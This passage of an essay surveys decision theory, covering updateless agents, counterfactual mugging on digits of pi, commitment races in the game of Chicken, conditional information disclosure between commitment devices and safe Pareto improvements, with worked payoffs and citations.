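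### If 5 were even

If the predictor uses the next digit of pi, which is 5, instead of a coin, he has to decide what she would have done if the digit had been even, though it could not have been. Nesov suggests that the predictor treat her mind as a program containing a routine that calculates digits of pi. The predictor replaces the routine's answer with "even", runs the rest of the program, and checks whether it pays.

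A less thorough predictor might tell a simulated copy of her that the digit is even and let the copy check. She could then pay only if her own calculation contradicts him. When the digit is odd, the copy finds the mistake and pays, so she gets $10,000. When it is even, she finds that he is right and keeps her $100. This policy is worth $5,000, which is more than always paying. But if the predictor also alters the copy's calculation, the copy refuses and the policy is worth nothing.

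Dai objected in a comment on Nesov's essay that there is no objective answer to what someone would do if a digit were different, because the answer depends on how the predictor makes the change. He also asked whether she should pay if the predictor used the number 0 instead of a digit of pi. To imagine that 0 is odd, the predictor would have to change much of what she knows about arithmetic. Nesov thought this was the same operation, only harder to perform.

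The predictor doesn't have to imagine anything impossible if he starts out as ignorant as she is. Suppose neither of them can work out the digit at noon. He estimates how likely she is to pay if it is even, and sets aside that fraction of $10,000 to give her if it is odd. At 2 p.m. they both calculate it. If he predicts her well, being someone who pays is still worth about $4,950 at noon. Dai's objection therefore applies to some predictors but doesn't remove the problem.

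### Promising before one can calculate

*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012) treats commitment as writing a program. An AI that can't yet calculate the digit must write a successor that can. The successor will meet the predictor, but the AI that wrote it gets the money. All that matters about the successor is whether it pays, so the AI is in effect deciding whether to accept a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. It accepts by writing a successor that pays even when the digit is as obvious to the successor as 2 + 2 = 4.

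A successor that could choose for itself would refuse the demand. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013), a report on a meeting at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes this as a conflict between a "stupid" agent and the "smart" one it builds.

An agent has to make the commitment while it understands the offer but doesn't know the digit. With a coin, anyone who hears of the offer before the toss is in that position, but with pi it depends on the order in which the agent thinks about things. Suppose one agent hears of the offer on Monday and calculates the digit on Tuesday, while another calculates the digit on Monday and hears of the offer on Tuesday. By Wednesday they know the same things. But the first agent could have signed a contract on Monday, whereas the second already knew when it heard of the offer that signing would cost it $100 and gain it nothing.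 If the predictor used 2 + 2 instead of pi, hardly any agent could have signed without knowing the answer, because almost all agents able to understand the offer would already know it.

Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) turns the idea of an early choice into a procedure. The agent thinks for a short time, chooses a policy for using whatever it works out later, and then thinks for longer. It pays the predictor if the digit was still too hard to calculate when it chose the policy. If it chooses earlier, it pays on easier digits too, but it must take more absurd possibilities seriously. Demski calls the procedure "a dirty trick" because it includes no principle for deciding when to choose.

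The agent may not even know whether it is choosing early enough. A commenter on Demski's *Two Types of Updatelessness* (2018) argues that an agent too weak to calculate a digit is also too weak to prove that the calculation is hard. For all it can prove, it may be about to find the answer. Demski replies that it could still make a good guess from experience.

### Soto's trade-off

An updateless agent can learn the digit as long as it decides beforehand which of its acts will depend on it. According to Soto, letting an act depend on a fact helps the agent when the fact bears on which act is best, but it can weaken the agent's bargaining position when others foresee how the agent will use the fact.

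If the agent knows exactly what lies ahead, it can avoid the trade-off. Suppose it will meet the predictor and will also enter a quiz that pays $1,000 for saying correctly whether the digit is odd or even. By even odds, its policies are worth:

| Policy | From the predictor | From the quiz | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the digit in both | $4,950 | $500 | $5,450 |
| Use the digit in both | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
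| Use the digit only in the quiz | $4,950 | $1,000 | $5,950 |

*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* describes an algorithm meant to find the best of these policies. The agent reasons with two versions of arithmetic, one with the added axiom that the digit is even and the other with the added axiom that it is odd. One version must contain a contradiction, but the agent can still use it as long as any proof of the contradiction is long. The agent estimates each program's expected utility by sampling random proofs about the program's results from both versions, then runs the program with the highest estimate. A program that calculates the digit before answering the quiz but pays the predictor whatever the digit is does well in both versions.

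Real agents don't know which situations they will face, or which facts will matter in them. An agent could learn everything and then use a rule to pick which facts to ignore, but the rule must decide whether to ignore the digit without depending on its value. Otherwise, the agent will see that the digit is even and that ignoring it would cost $100, so it will use the digit and refuse to pay, and the predictor will foresee this. Someone also has to choose the rule, and unless they don't know the digit either, they have the same reason to choose a rule that lets the agent refuse.

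Savage's freedom to ignore an observation is therefore not enough here. The agent must also decide which facts to ignore before it knows what they are. Soto doesn't think any rule can do this well for every set of starting beliefs. But he thinks agents might notice that some kinds of facts are usually safe to learn, and that this could solve much of the problem in practice.

### Updating only on calculations

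One answer is to be updateless about observations but not about calculations. Such an agent pays after a coin toss but refuses once it has calculated the digit. A commenter on Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024; UDT stands for updateless decision theory) favours a view of this kind, in which an agent should keep relying on its prior (the probabilities it starts with) about physics but learn about logic.

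One reason to treat a coin flip and a digit of pi differently comes from a commenter on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, who points out that an updateless agent normally compares policies across a fixed collection of possible worlds. When the agent sees tails, it learns which of these worlds it is in, but calculating a digit changes how good each policy looks, because the agent learns what the worlds are like or that some of them were never possible.

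This agent never has to give money away for the sake of a logically impossible case. But if it learns about the predictor before it can calculate the digit, it will want a contract that makes it pay. Because it gains from being able to commit, it is unstable by Soto's test. Its defenders can accept this and let it use contracts, as followers of CDT and EDT do.

Observations are also hard to separate from calculations. Another commenter on the 2012 essay imagines a safe whose combination is the answer to a mathematical problem. Anyone who solves the problem can see what is in the safe, so uncertainty about the contents feels the same as uncertainty about the mathematics. Reading a digit off a calculator is similar, because the reader observes a screen but learns a mathematical fact. In *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019), Demski says that updatelessness still seems right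 for empirical uncertainty but doesn't seem to make sense for logical uncertainty. He is uncomfortable treating the two so differently, though, and suspects there is no clean division between them.

### Updating on neither

An agent could instead be updateless about both coin flips and digits of pi. It would then pay in both versions of Nesov's problem and would not want a contract in either. A commenter on *Two Types of Updatelessness* argues that rationality requires this, because any other kind of agent would soon replace itself with one that pays.

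*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* shows how much this could cost. Suppose the predictor comes back every week and makes the same offer about the same digit. If the digit had been odd, he would have paid $10,000 every week. The calculation that justified the first payment also justifies every later one, so after a hundred weeks the agent has spent $10,000. An agent that is updateless about both never stops paying, though it has known from the start that the case it is paying for is impossible.

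Demski suggests that the agent might pay only some of the time if it treated the odd and even cases as two parties to a bargain. Suppose the agent has $500, the predictor will come five times, and a fair bargain maximizes the product of the two parties' final amounts. Agreeing twice leaves $20,500 in the odd case and $300 in the even one, a product of 6.15 million. Agreeing once gives 4.2 million and agreeing three times gives 6.1 million, so the agent should agree twice. But Demski admits that the even case gains nothing, so this bargain would have to be part of a larger one.

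Bad starting beliefs are a more general problem. In another of Demski's examples, an agent starts out thinking that it has a 50% chance of ending up in a world ruled by lizards, who reward agents for updating. Suppose the lizards give $20,000 to anyone who would refuse to pay Nesov's predictor on Earth. Refusing is worth 0.5 × $20,000 = $10,000, and paying is worth 0.5 × $4,950 = $2,475. The agent therefore refuses, and keeps refusing however long it lives on Earth without seeing a lizard. Agents need to start with a wide range of possibilities to learn about the world, but a wide range will probably include some like this one.

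An agent can't be updateless about all of mathematics either, because it needs some mathematics to compare policies. *Two Types of Updatelessness* discusses a predictor who asks whether a very large number is prime. The agent should know enough to understand the offer but not enough to answer the question. Demski sees no clear line between these two levels of knowledge, since many quick tests give evidence about whether a number is prime.

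The predictor may also have chosen the question unfairly. For example, a predictor might say he would have given the agent $100 if the second prime number were 4, and ask for $1. Demski and the commenter who proposed this case both doubt that the agent should pay. If a predictor searches for complicated falsehoods and offers rewards only if they are true, anyone who pays will always lose, however uncertain they were about the mathematics. If he picks truths and falsehoods equally often, paying can be a good policy even when the falsehood he mentions is obvious. At Nesov's stakes, paying is worthwhile if the rewarded case has more than about a 1% chance of being true.

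### Using the probabilities one should have had

Open-minded updatelessness is a compromise that lets an agent revise its prior without conditioning on everything it learns. When the agent thinks of a new possibility, it works out what prior it should have had if it had been aware of that possibility from the start, then follows the policy that is best under that prior. One of the approach's proposers adds in a comment on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* that an agent can also revise its prior by reflecting on how to choose one. An open-minded agent that first hears of Nesov's predictor can therefore still give the digit even odds and pay. It could also decide that the lizards never deserved a 50% probability and stop letting them influence its choices.

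Demski supports this kind of view with an example about designing an AI. Suppose people want the AI to make updateless choices using the human prior, but they have two candidates for that prior and can't tell which is correct. If the AI could find out, they would want it to do so and use the correct one, not divide its confidence equally between them forever. Demski thinks people are in a similar position, because they are still working out which prior they endorse.

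Other people can exploit this willingness to revise. Suppose a woman has a rival who can predict her policy. He may demand $1 and threaten to do $10 of damage if she refuses. She thinks all rivals are ordinary, meaning they make demands only if they expect her to give in. She therefore plans to refuse and expects no demands. When she receives one, it occurs to her for the first time that some rivals might be stubborn and make demands no matter how they expect her to respond.

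Let q be the probability she should have assigned at the start to her rival being stubborn. A policy of refusing costs her $10 × q on average, because ordinary rivals leave her alone and stubborn ones carry out the threat. A policy of giving in costs her $1, because both kinds then make the demand. If q is above 10%, an open-minded woman gives in. An ordinary rival who foresees this will make the demand just to get her to consider that rivals might be stubborn.

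Proponents of open-mindedness reply that she is no worse off than if she had known about stubborn rivals from the start, since she would then have planned to give in and ordinary rivals would have exploited that too. A stricter version of open-mindedness keeps the old policy whenever revising it would let someone exploit her. This protects her from ordinary rivals, but if q is 20%, refusing costs her $2 on average instead of $1. The proponents prefer the version that can be exploited. Critics worry that rivals could still gain by deliberately doing things she hadn't imagined.

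The digit of pi raises a further objection. Someone may think of a mathematical question and see its answer at the same moment. They then have to decide what probability they should have given each answer before they knew it, and there is no generally accepted way to do this. An agent that revises its prior may also have reason to replace itself beforehand with one that won't. Demski answers that nobody has proved fully updateless agents would keep their own rule either, and that an agent with a broad and foolish prior would probably replace itself out of ignorance.

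### When every possible self gains

In some problems, the choice of prior matters much less. *Two Types of Updatelessness* distinguishes all-upside cases from mixed-upside cases. In all-upside cases, the agent gains by its own present standards from acting as its earlier self would have wanted. In mixed-upside cases, one possible self accepts a loss so that another can gain.

Demski's example of an all-upside case is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent can think for longer than the predictor, so it can simulate him and calculate what he put in the opaque box. If the agent lets its choice depend on the result, it will take both boxes whatever it finds. A predictor who understands this in general terms leaves the opaque box empty, and the agent gets $1,000. If the agent chooses one box before doing the calculation and sticks to that choice, the predictor can foresee that too,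 and the agent gets $1 million.

The agent that takes one box also receives the million, so it doesn't have to weigh one possible self against another. A commenter replies that a different possible self gains here too, since the agent who faces a full box is not the agent who would have faced an empty one. Demski agrees that each policy rules out some possible worlds. But in this case the change is definitely an improvement, whereas in Nesov's problem it is a gamble.

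The game in which Nesov's predictor asks for $100 on either result is also an all-upside case. If the predictor uses a digit of pi instead of a coin, an agent that always pays gains $9,900 whether the digit is odd or even. This only requires the predictor to have a definite way of working out what the agent would have done if the digit had the other parity. The agent doesn't need to give the digit even odds, or ever to have been ignorant of it.

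Demski suggests that agents may need different methods for the two kinds of problem. They could aim for a firm guarantee of doing well in all-upside cases and accept something weaker and messier in mixed-upside ones. He thinks mixed-upside updatelessness "falls apart" when the uncertainty is logical, but that all-upside updatelessness may still be achievable.

### A date or a prior

A lack of commitment power explains the losses well in all-upside cases. An agent that takes both boxes after simulating the predictor would have done better with a binding promise to take one, whatever its initial probabilities.

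A lack of commitment power also explains the loss of the agent that heard of Nesov's offer on Monday and calculated the digit on Tuesday. If that agent had been able to sign a contract on Monday, its expected gain would have been $4,950 by its own probabilities. But at no time did the agent that calculated the digit first understand the offer and have a reason to sign. Its refusal to pay is a loss only under probabilities that it never held while it knew about the offer.

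An updateless agent doesn't need such a date, so the order in which it learned things doesn't matter. But it does need a prior, and its history may not provide one. Nearly everyone agrees that a fair coin has even odds before it is tossed. The digit, however, has always been 8, so even odds describe only the uncertainty of someone who hasn't worked it out. An agent pays if its prior leaves out the digit and refuses otherwise. It can't settle which prior to use by asking what it would have signed, because the answer depends on how much it is supposed to have known at the time.

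## Two drivers who would rather not know that the other has committed

In the game of Chicken, both players have a reason to commit, whereas in most of the cases so far only one person does. Two drivers speed towards each other, and each can go straight or swerve. If only one swerves, she loses 1 and the other wins 1. If both swerve, each gets 0, and if both go straight, they crash and lose 10 each.

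Each driver wants to do the opposite of what the other does. If they choose at the same moment and have no way of knowing who should give way, then in the natural equilibrium each goes straight 10% of the time. Swerving against such a driver is worth 0.1 × (−1) = −0.1, and going straight is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1, so neither has a reason to change. Both would do better if they always swerved, but then each would be tempted to go straight.

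Suppose one driver sees the other's choice before making her own. If he knows this and expects her to do what is best for her, he goes straight. She swerves and gets −1, so the free information lowers her payoff by 0.9. If she sees his choice secretly, he still goes straight only 10% of the time. She does the opposite of whatever he does and averages 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.8.

She does even better if she visibly binds herself to go straight whatever she sees, because he then swerves. Conitzer (2016), in *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment*, notes that a visible commitment by one player alone "sometimes helps, and never hurts" that player. But if both bind themselves this way before either learns what the other has done, each loses 10.

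| Situation | She gets | He gets |
|---|---|---|
| Neither sees the other's choice | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| She sees his choice, and he knows it | −1 | 1 |
| She sees his choice secretly | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| She has visibly bound herself to go straight | 1 | −1 |
| Both have bound themselves to go straight | −10 | −10 |

### A race to commit

Suppose he has already bound himself to go straight, and she finds out. She swerves and gets −1. She could still bind herself to go straight, but that would now cause a crash, so her power to commit doesn't help her.

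Once he has committed, she is better off knowing it, because she can then swerve for certain and get −1. If she didn't know and went straight 10% of the time, she would average 0.9 × (−1) − 0.1 × 10 = −1.9. She loses because he committed expecting her to find out. If he had known that she never could, committing would have gained him nothing, and each driver's expected payoff would have been −0.1.

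She can protect herself by committing before she learns what he has done, but he can do the same. Daniel Kokotajlo calls this a commitment race in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019). He considers agents who care only about the consequences of their acts, not how a situation came about. He calls them bullies because they threaten anyone who is likely to give in, and cowards because they give in to credible threats. Among such agents, whoever commits first can largely control what the others do. Each therefore wants to commit before learning about the others' commitments, so two drivers may throw out their steering wheels at the same moment.

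A driver can commit first without committing earlier by the clock. She can also learn of the other driver's commitment by thinking about how he reasons, which gives her a reason to stop thinking and commit before she reaches a conclusion that would make her swerve.

Kokotajlo argues that the race pushes even intelligent agents to commit before they are wise enough to foresee the disaster and make better commitments. They would all benefit if everyone learned more first, but each benefits from committing early.

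The drivers can be worse off with commitment devices even if they use them sensibly. Suppose they must decide at the same moment whether to bind themselves to go straight, and each then learns what the other decided. If only one is bound, the other swerves. If neither is, they play as before and each expects a payoff of −0.1.

Suppose the other driver binds himself with probability q. A driver then expects 1 − 11q if she binds herself and −0.1 − 0.9q if she holds back, so binding is better when q is below about 10.9%. In the symmetric equilibrium, each driver binds with this probability and expects about −0.2. The devices about double each driver's expected loss and raise the chance of a crash from 1% to about 2%.

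*Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* (2026) proves a related result for players who can commit to burning money after certain outcomes. In one game, the players' combined payoff is 6 in every equilibrium without commitments, but it is lower in at least one equilibrium when both can commit at the same time.

Commitments can clash even if nobody means to be aggressive. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, two AIs bind themselves to punish bullies severely, but they use different formulas to decide what counts as a fair bargain. When they meet many years later, each treats the other's reasonable demand as bullying, and all-out war follows. *CLR's safe Pareto improvements research agenda* (2026), from the Center on Long-Term Risk, gives a simpler example in which two AIs each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource before either can check what the other has done.

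### Making commitment unprofitable

Yudkowsky thinks commitment races happen only between agents who respond foolishly to a committed opponent. Suppose he and another person get $10 if they agree on how to divide it and nothing otherwise. If the other person demands $6 and Yudkowsky considers $5 fair, he agrees with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other person then averages slightly less than $5, and can't avoid this by committing to the demand earlier.

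A driver can use the same idea in Chicken. Suppose she goes straight 10% of the time against an opponent who has bound himself to go straight. He then averages 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1, which is worse than the 0 he would get if both swerved. If he understands this beforehand, he has no reason to commit.

If he has committed anyway, resisting gives her −1.9 instead of the −1 she would get by always swerving. If she and any driver she discourages both swerve, then compared with always swerving, she gains 1 from each driver she discourages and loses 0.9 from each one she doesn't. The policy is therefore worthwhile only if it discourages more than about 47% of those who would otherwise have committed.

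Whether she discourages him depends on what he believes when he decides. If he thinks she will resist in this way with probability s and otherwise give in, committing is worth 1 − 1.1s to him, so he still prefers it to mutual swerving unless s is above 91%. A driver who always went straight against committed opponents would discourage anyone who thought there was more than a 9% chance that she was like that, but she would lose 10 each time she failed to discourage an opponent.

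DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, criticizes proposals of this kind in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023). He says they work if nearly everyone adopts them, or if other people choose their policies in response. But the driver who resists refuses to adapt fully to other people's commitments because that would let them exploit her, and others may refuse to adapt to her policy for the same reason. In a comment on *CLR's safe Pareto improvements research agenda*, he adds that threatening her may be irrational for someone who knows her policy, but that the person may have committed to the threat earlier, when they expected her to have a different policy.

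Dai has thought about commitment races on and off since 2009 and says he hasn't made much progress. He doesn't know how to turn Yudkowsky's answer for one game into a general decision theory. Yudkowsky agreed that there is a basic structural problem he can't resolve, and said he had only described properties that a solution would need.

### Two updateless drivers

An updateless agent doesn't need a commitment device, so it can't get one too late. But Soto argues that updatelessness won't end commitment races and may even cause them. An updateless driver who has thought about the game for only a few seconds may decide that learning more would weaken her position, and settle on going straight.

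Yudkowsky replied that this misdescribes updatelessness. He considers updatelessness "exactly that sort of thinking which prevents you from being harmed by information", because an updateless agent won't abandon its earlier policy over what it learns. He makes an exception for cases where somebody punishes the agent for learning.

Soto agreed and said that his description of updateless agents as scared of information was a simplification. But an agent's prior determines which information it will act on, so two agents with different priors may choose policies that conflict.

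For example, suppose a driver's prior gives a 95% probability that the other driver will work out her policy and respond in whatever way is best for him, and a 5% probability that he will go straight regardless. A policy of going straight whatever she learns is worth 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.45 to her. If her policy is to swerve when she learns that he has committed, he will foresee this and commit, so she will get −1. She therefore goes straight whatever she learns.

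He has the corresponding beliefs about her, so he also goes straight, and they both lose 10. Each followed the policy that was best by their own prior. Either driver could have saved 9 by acting on the news that the other was going straight, so information didn't cause this loss.

DiGiovanni makes the same point in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*. If neither of two updateless agents lets its acts depend on the other's demands, they are back to playing Chicken with simultaneous moves. He thinks open-minded updatelessness can correct commitments an agent made because it overlooked something, but not those it made because it expected the other side to give way.

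Soto takes Yudkowsky to believe that superintelligent agents would be clever enough to avoid outcomes that are worse for everyone. He replies that greater intelligence doesn't make every task easier. A better Go player still finds it hard to beat a copy of herself. More intelligent agents may find better ways to cooperate, but also better ways to get a larger share.

Kokotajlo compares becoming updateless to making many commitments at once. When he first learned about updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on, but he is now glad that he couldn't bind himself.

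### Programs designed to be safe from information

One of Soto's readers argued that information should never hurt a well-designed program, because the program can always do what it would have done without the information. On this view, if the program calculates that some information has negative value, that shows it would mishandle the information. Its designers can then correct that part of its policy, using a binding commitment if necessary.

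This is Savage's freedom to ignore an observation, plus a commitment that makes the program use that freedom. Soto answered that only a completely updateless program could meet this standard in every situation. If such a program starts with bad beliefs, it may follow a terrible policy without ever calculating that anything is wrong. He accepted, though, that good design might work for some starting beliefs.

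The two updateless drivers illustrate his answer. Each will go straight whether or not she learns that the other has committed, so the value of the news to her is zero rather than negative. Both drivers pass the reader's test, but they still crash because both go straight.

The essay *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) proposed another design (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). An AI could avoid being influenced by another AI's commitment by not simulating the other until it had made its own. Within days, the essay's author reported a potentially fatal flaw in this argument, but still thinks the proposal might prevent disaster when both sides have raced to commit and their demands overlap slightly.

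Kokotajlo has suggested that an AI could keep learning about most things but put off thinking about what hostile agents might commit to until it has found a good bargaining policy. This may be sensible, but it is a form of strategic ignorance, like that of the smoker who avoids learning her risk.

### Revealing information only to someone who has committed

Two-sided commitment is less dangerous if each side's commitment can depend on the other's. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) study commitment devices that can take each other into account. Each player chooses a device that determines how the player acts and who, if anyone, receives the player's private information.

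Their main example is a territorial dispute between two countries. To put numbers on it, suppose the territory is worth 1 and a war would cost each country 0.1. Country B is strong with probability 1/4 and weak otherwise. It would win a war 60% of the time if strong and 20% of the time if weak. Country A doesn't know whether B is strong or weak, and offers it a share of the territory. B will fight if its share is below 0.5 when strong, or below 0.1 when weak.

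If A offers 0.5, it keeps 0.5 for certain. If it offers 0.1, it keeps 0.9 when B is weak. When B is strong, they fight, and the war leaves A with 0.3 and B with 0.5 on average. A makes the low offer because it is worth 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.75 to A on average.

A strong B could prove its strength by admitting inspectors. But the inspectors would also discover a weak point in its defences, and A would use this knowledge to attack. B therefore keeps them out, and the war that follows hurts both countries. Like the receiver in Whitmeyer's communication games, A would gain if it could promise not to exploit everything its inspectors learned.

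Conditional disclosure makes such a promise possible. B's device admits the inspectors only if A's device commits A to leave the weak point alone and to offer 0.6 if B is strong. A strong B then gets 0.6 instead of 0.5, and a weak B still gets 0.1. A's average rises from 0.75 to 0.775.

DiGiovanni and Clifton make several strong assumptions. The players start with the same probabilities for what each might privately know. They can withhold private information but can't fake it. Their devices can respond to one another, and everyone can coordinate using a random signal they all trust.

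Under these assumptions, a feasible set of payoffs can arise in equilibrium if it gives each player at least as much as he could expect when the others punish him and withhold their private information. Every efficient outcome, in which nobody can be made better off without making somebody else worse off, can therefore arise if it meets that minimum. Without conditional disclosure, players with private information can't always reach such outcomes in equilibrium.

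The devices in the proof cooperate only with the exact devices they expect to meet. DiGiovanni and Clifton also describe more flexible computer programs, each of which simulates the others to check that they disclose and cooperate. Each program has a small probability ε of cooperating without checking, which prevents an endless chain of simulations. Other players can exploit this, but they gain at most (1 − ε)⁻² − 1 times the largest payoff in the game, or about 2% of that payoff if ε is 1%.

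The theorem shows that good outcomes are possible, but not that the players will choose the same one. In Chicken, the equilibria include one in which both drivers swerve and another in which she swerves and he goes straight. Suppose her device is designed for the first and his for the second. Each device then punishes the other driver as harshly as it can, which in Chicken means going straight, so they crash.

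DiGiovanni and Clifton leave open how players can agree on an equilibrium. They also say that their devices require more transparency and stronger commitment abilities than human institutions or AI systems had when they wrote. Sharing a program's code might reveal private information, so they suggest that copies of the programs could inspect each other inside a secure box that releases only what the devices have agreed to disclose.

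### Making a clash less costly

Programs that can read each other's code may still clash if their owners have the wrong beliefs about each other. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives the example of two AI assistants arranging a meeting between their owners. Each owner gets 3 from meeting in his own favourite time slot, 1 from meeting in the other's favourite or in a third slot, and 0 from not meeting. Suppose each owner expects the other to submit a program that gives way to any program that always chooses its owner's favourite slot. Both owners then submit programs that always choose their own favourite, and they don't meet.

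DiGiovanni and colleagues propose programs that can renegotiate. If the original choices would clash and both programs propose the same better outcome, they adopt it. In the example, they could switch to the third slot. This change is called a safe Pareto improvement because it leaves nobody worse off, whatever the original strategies were.

Under some assumptions about the players' beliefs, including that nobody will punish a program for being willing to renegotiate, each player can secure at least the lowest payoff he would get in any efficient outcome. In Chicken this is −1, the payoff from giving way completely. If the drivers' commitments clash, renegotiation could therefore reduce each driver's loss from 10 to 1.

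But the drivers may become more aggressive if they know that they will each lose only 1 in a clash. Going straight is then never worse than swerving, and it is better if the other driver swerves. If both go straight for this reason, each gets −1, which is worse than the −0.1 they expected when a crash was still dangerous.

*CLR's safe Pareto improvements research agenda* addresses this problem by having the parties make a clash less harmful while committing to bargain as if it were as harmful as before. If the drivers do this, each still goes straight only 10% of the time, and their expected payoff rises from −0.1 to −0.01. But each must be able to trust the other not to go straight more often now that a clash is less harmful. The agenda leaves open under what conditions people would accept such an arrangement.
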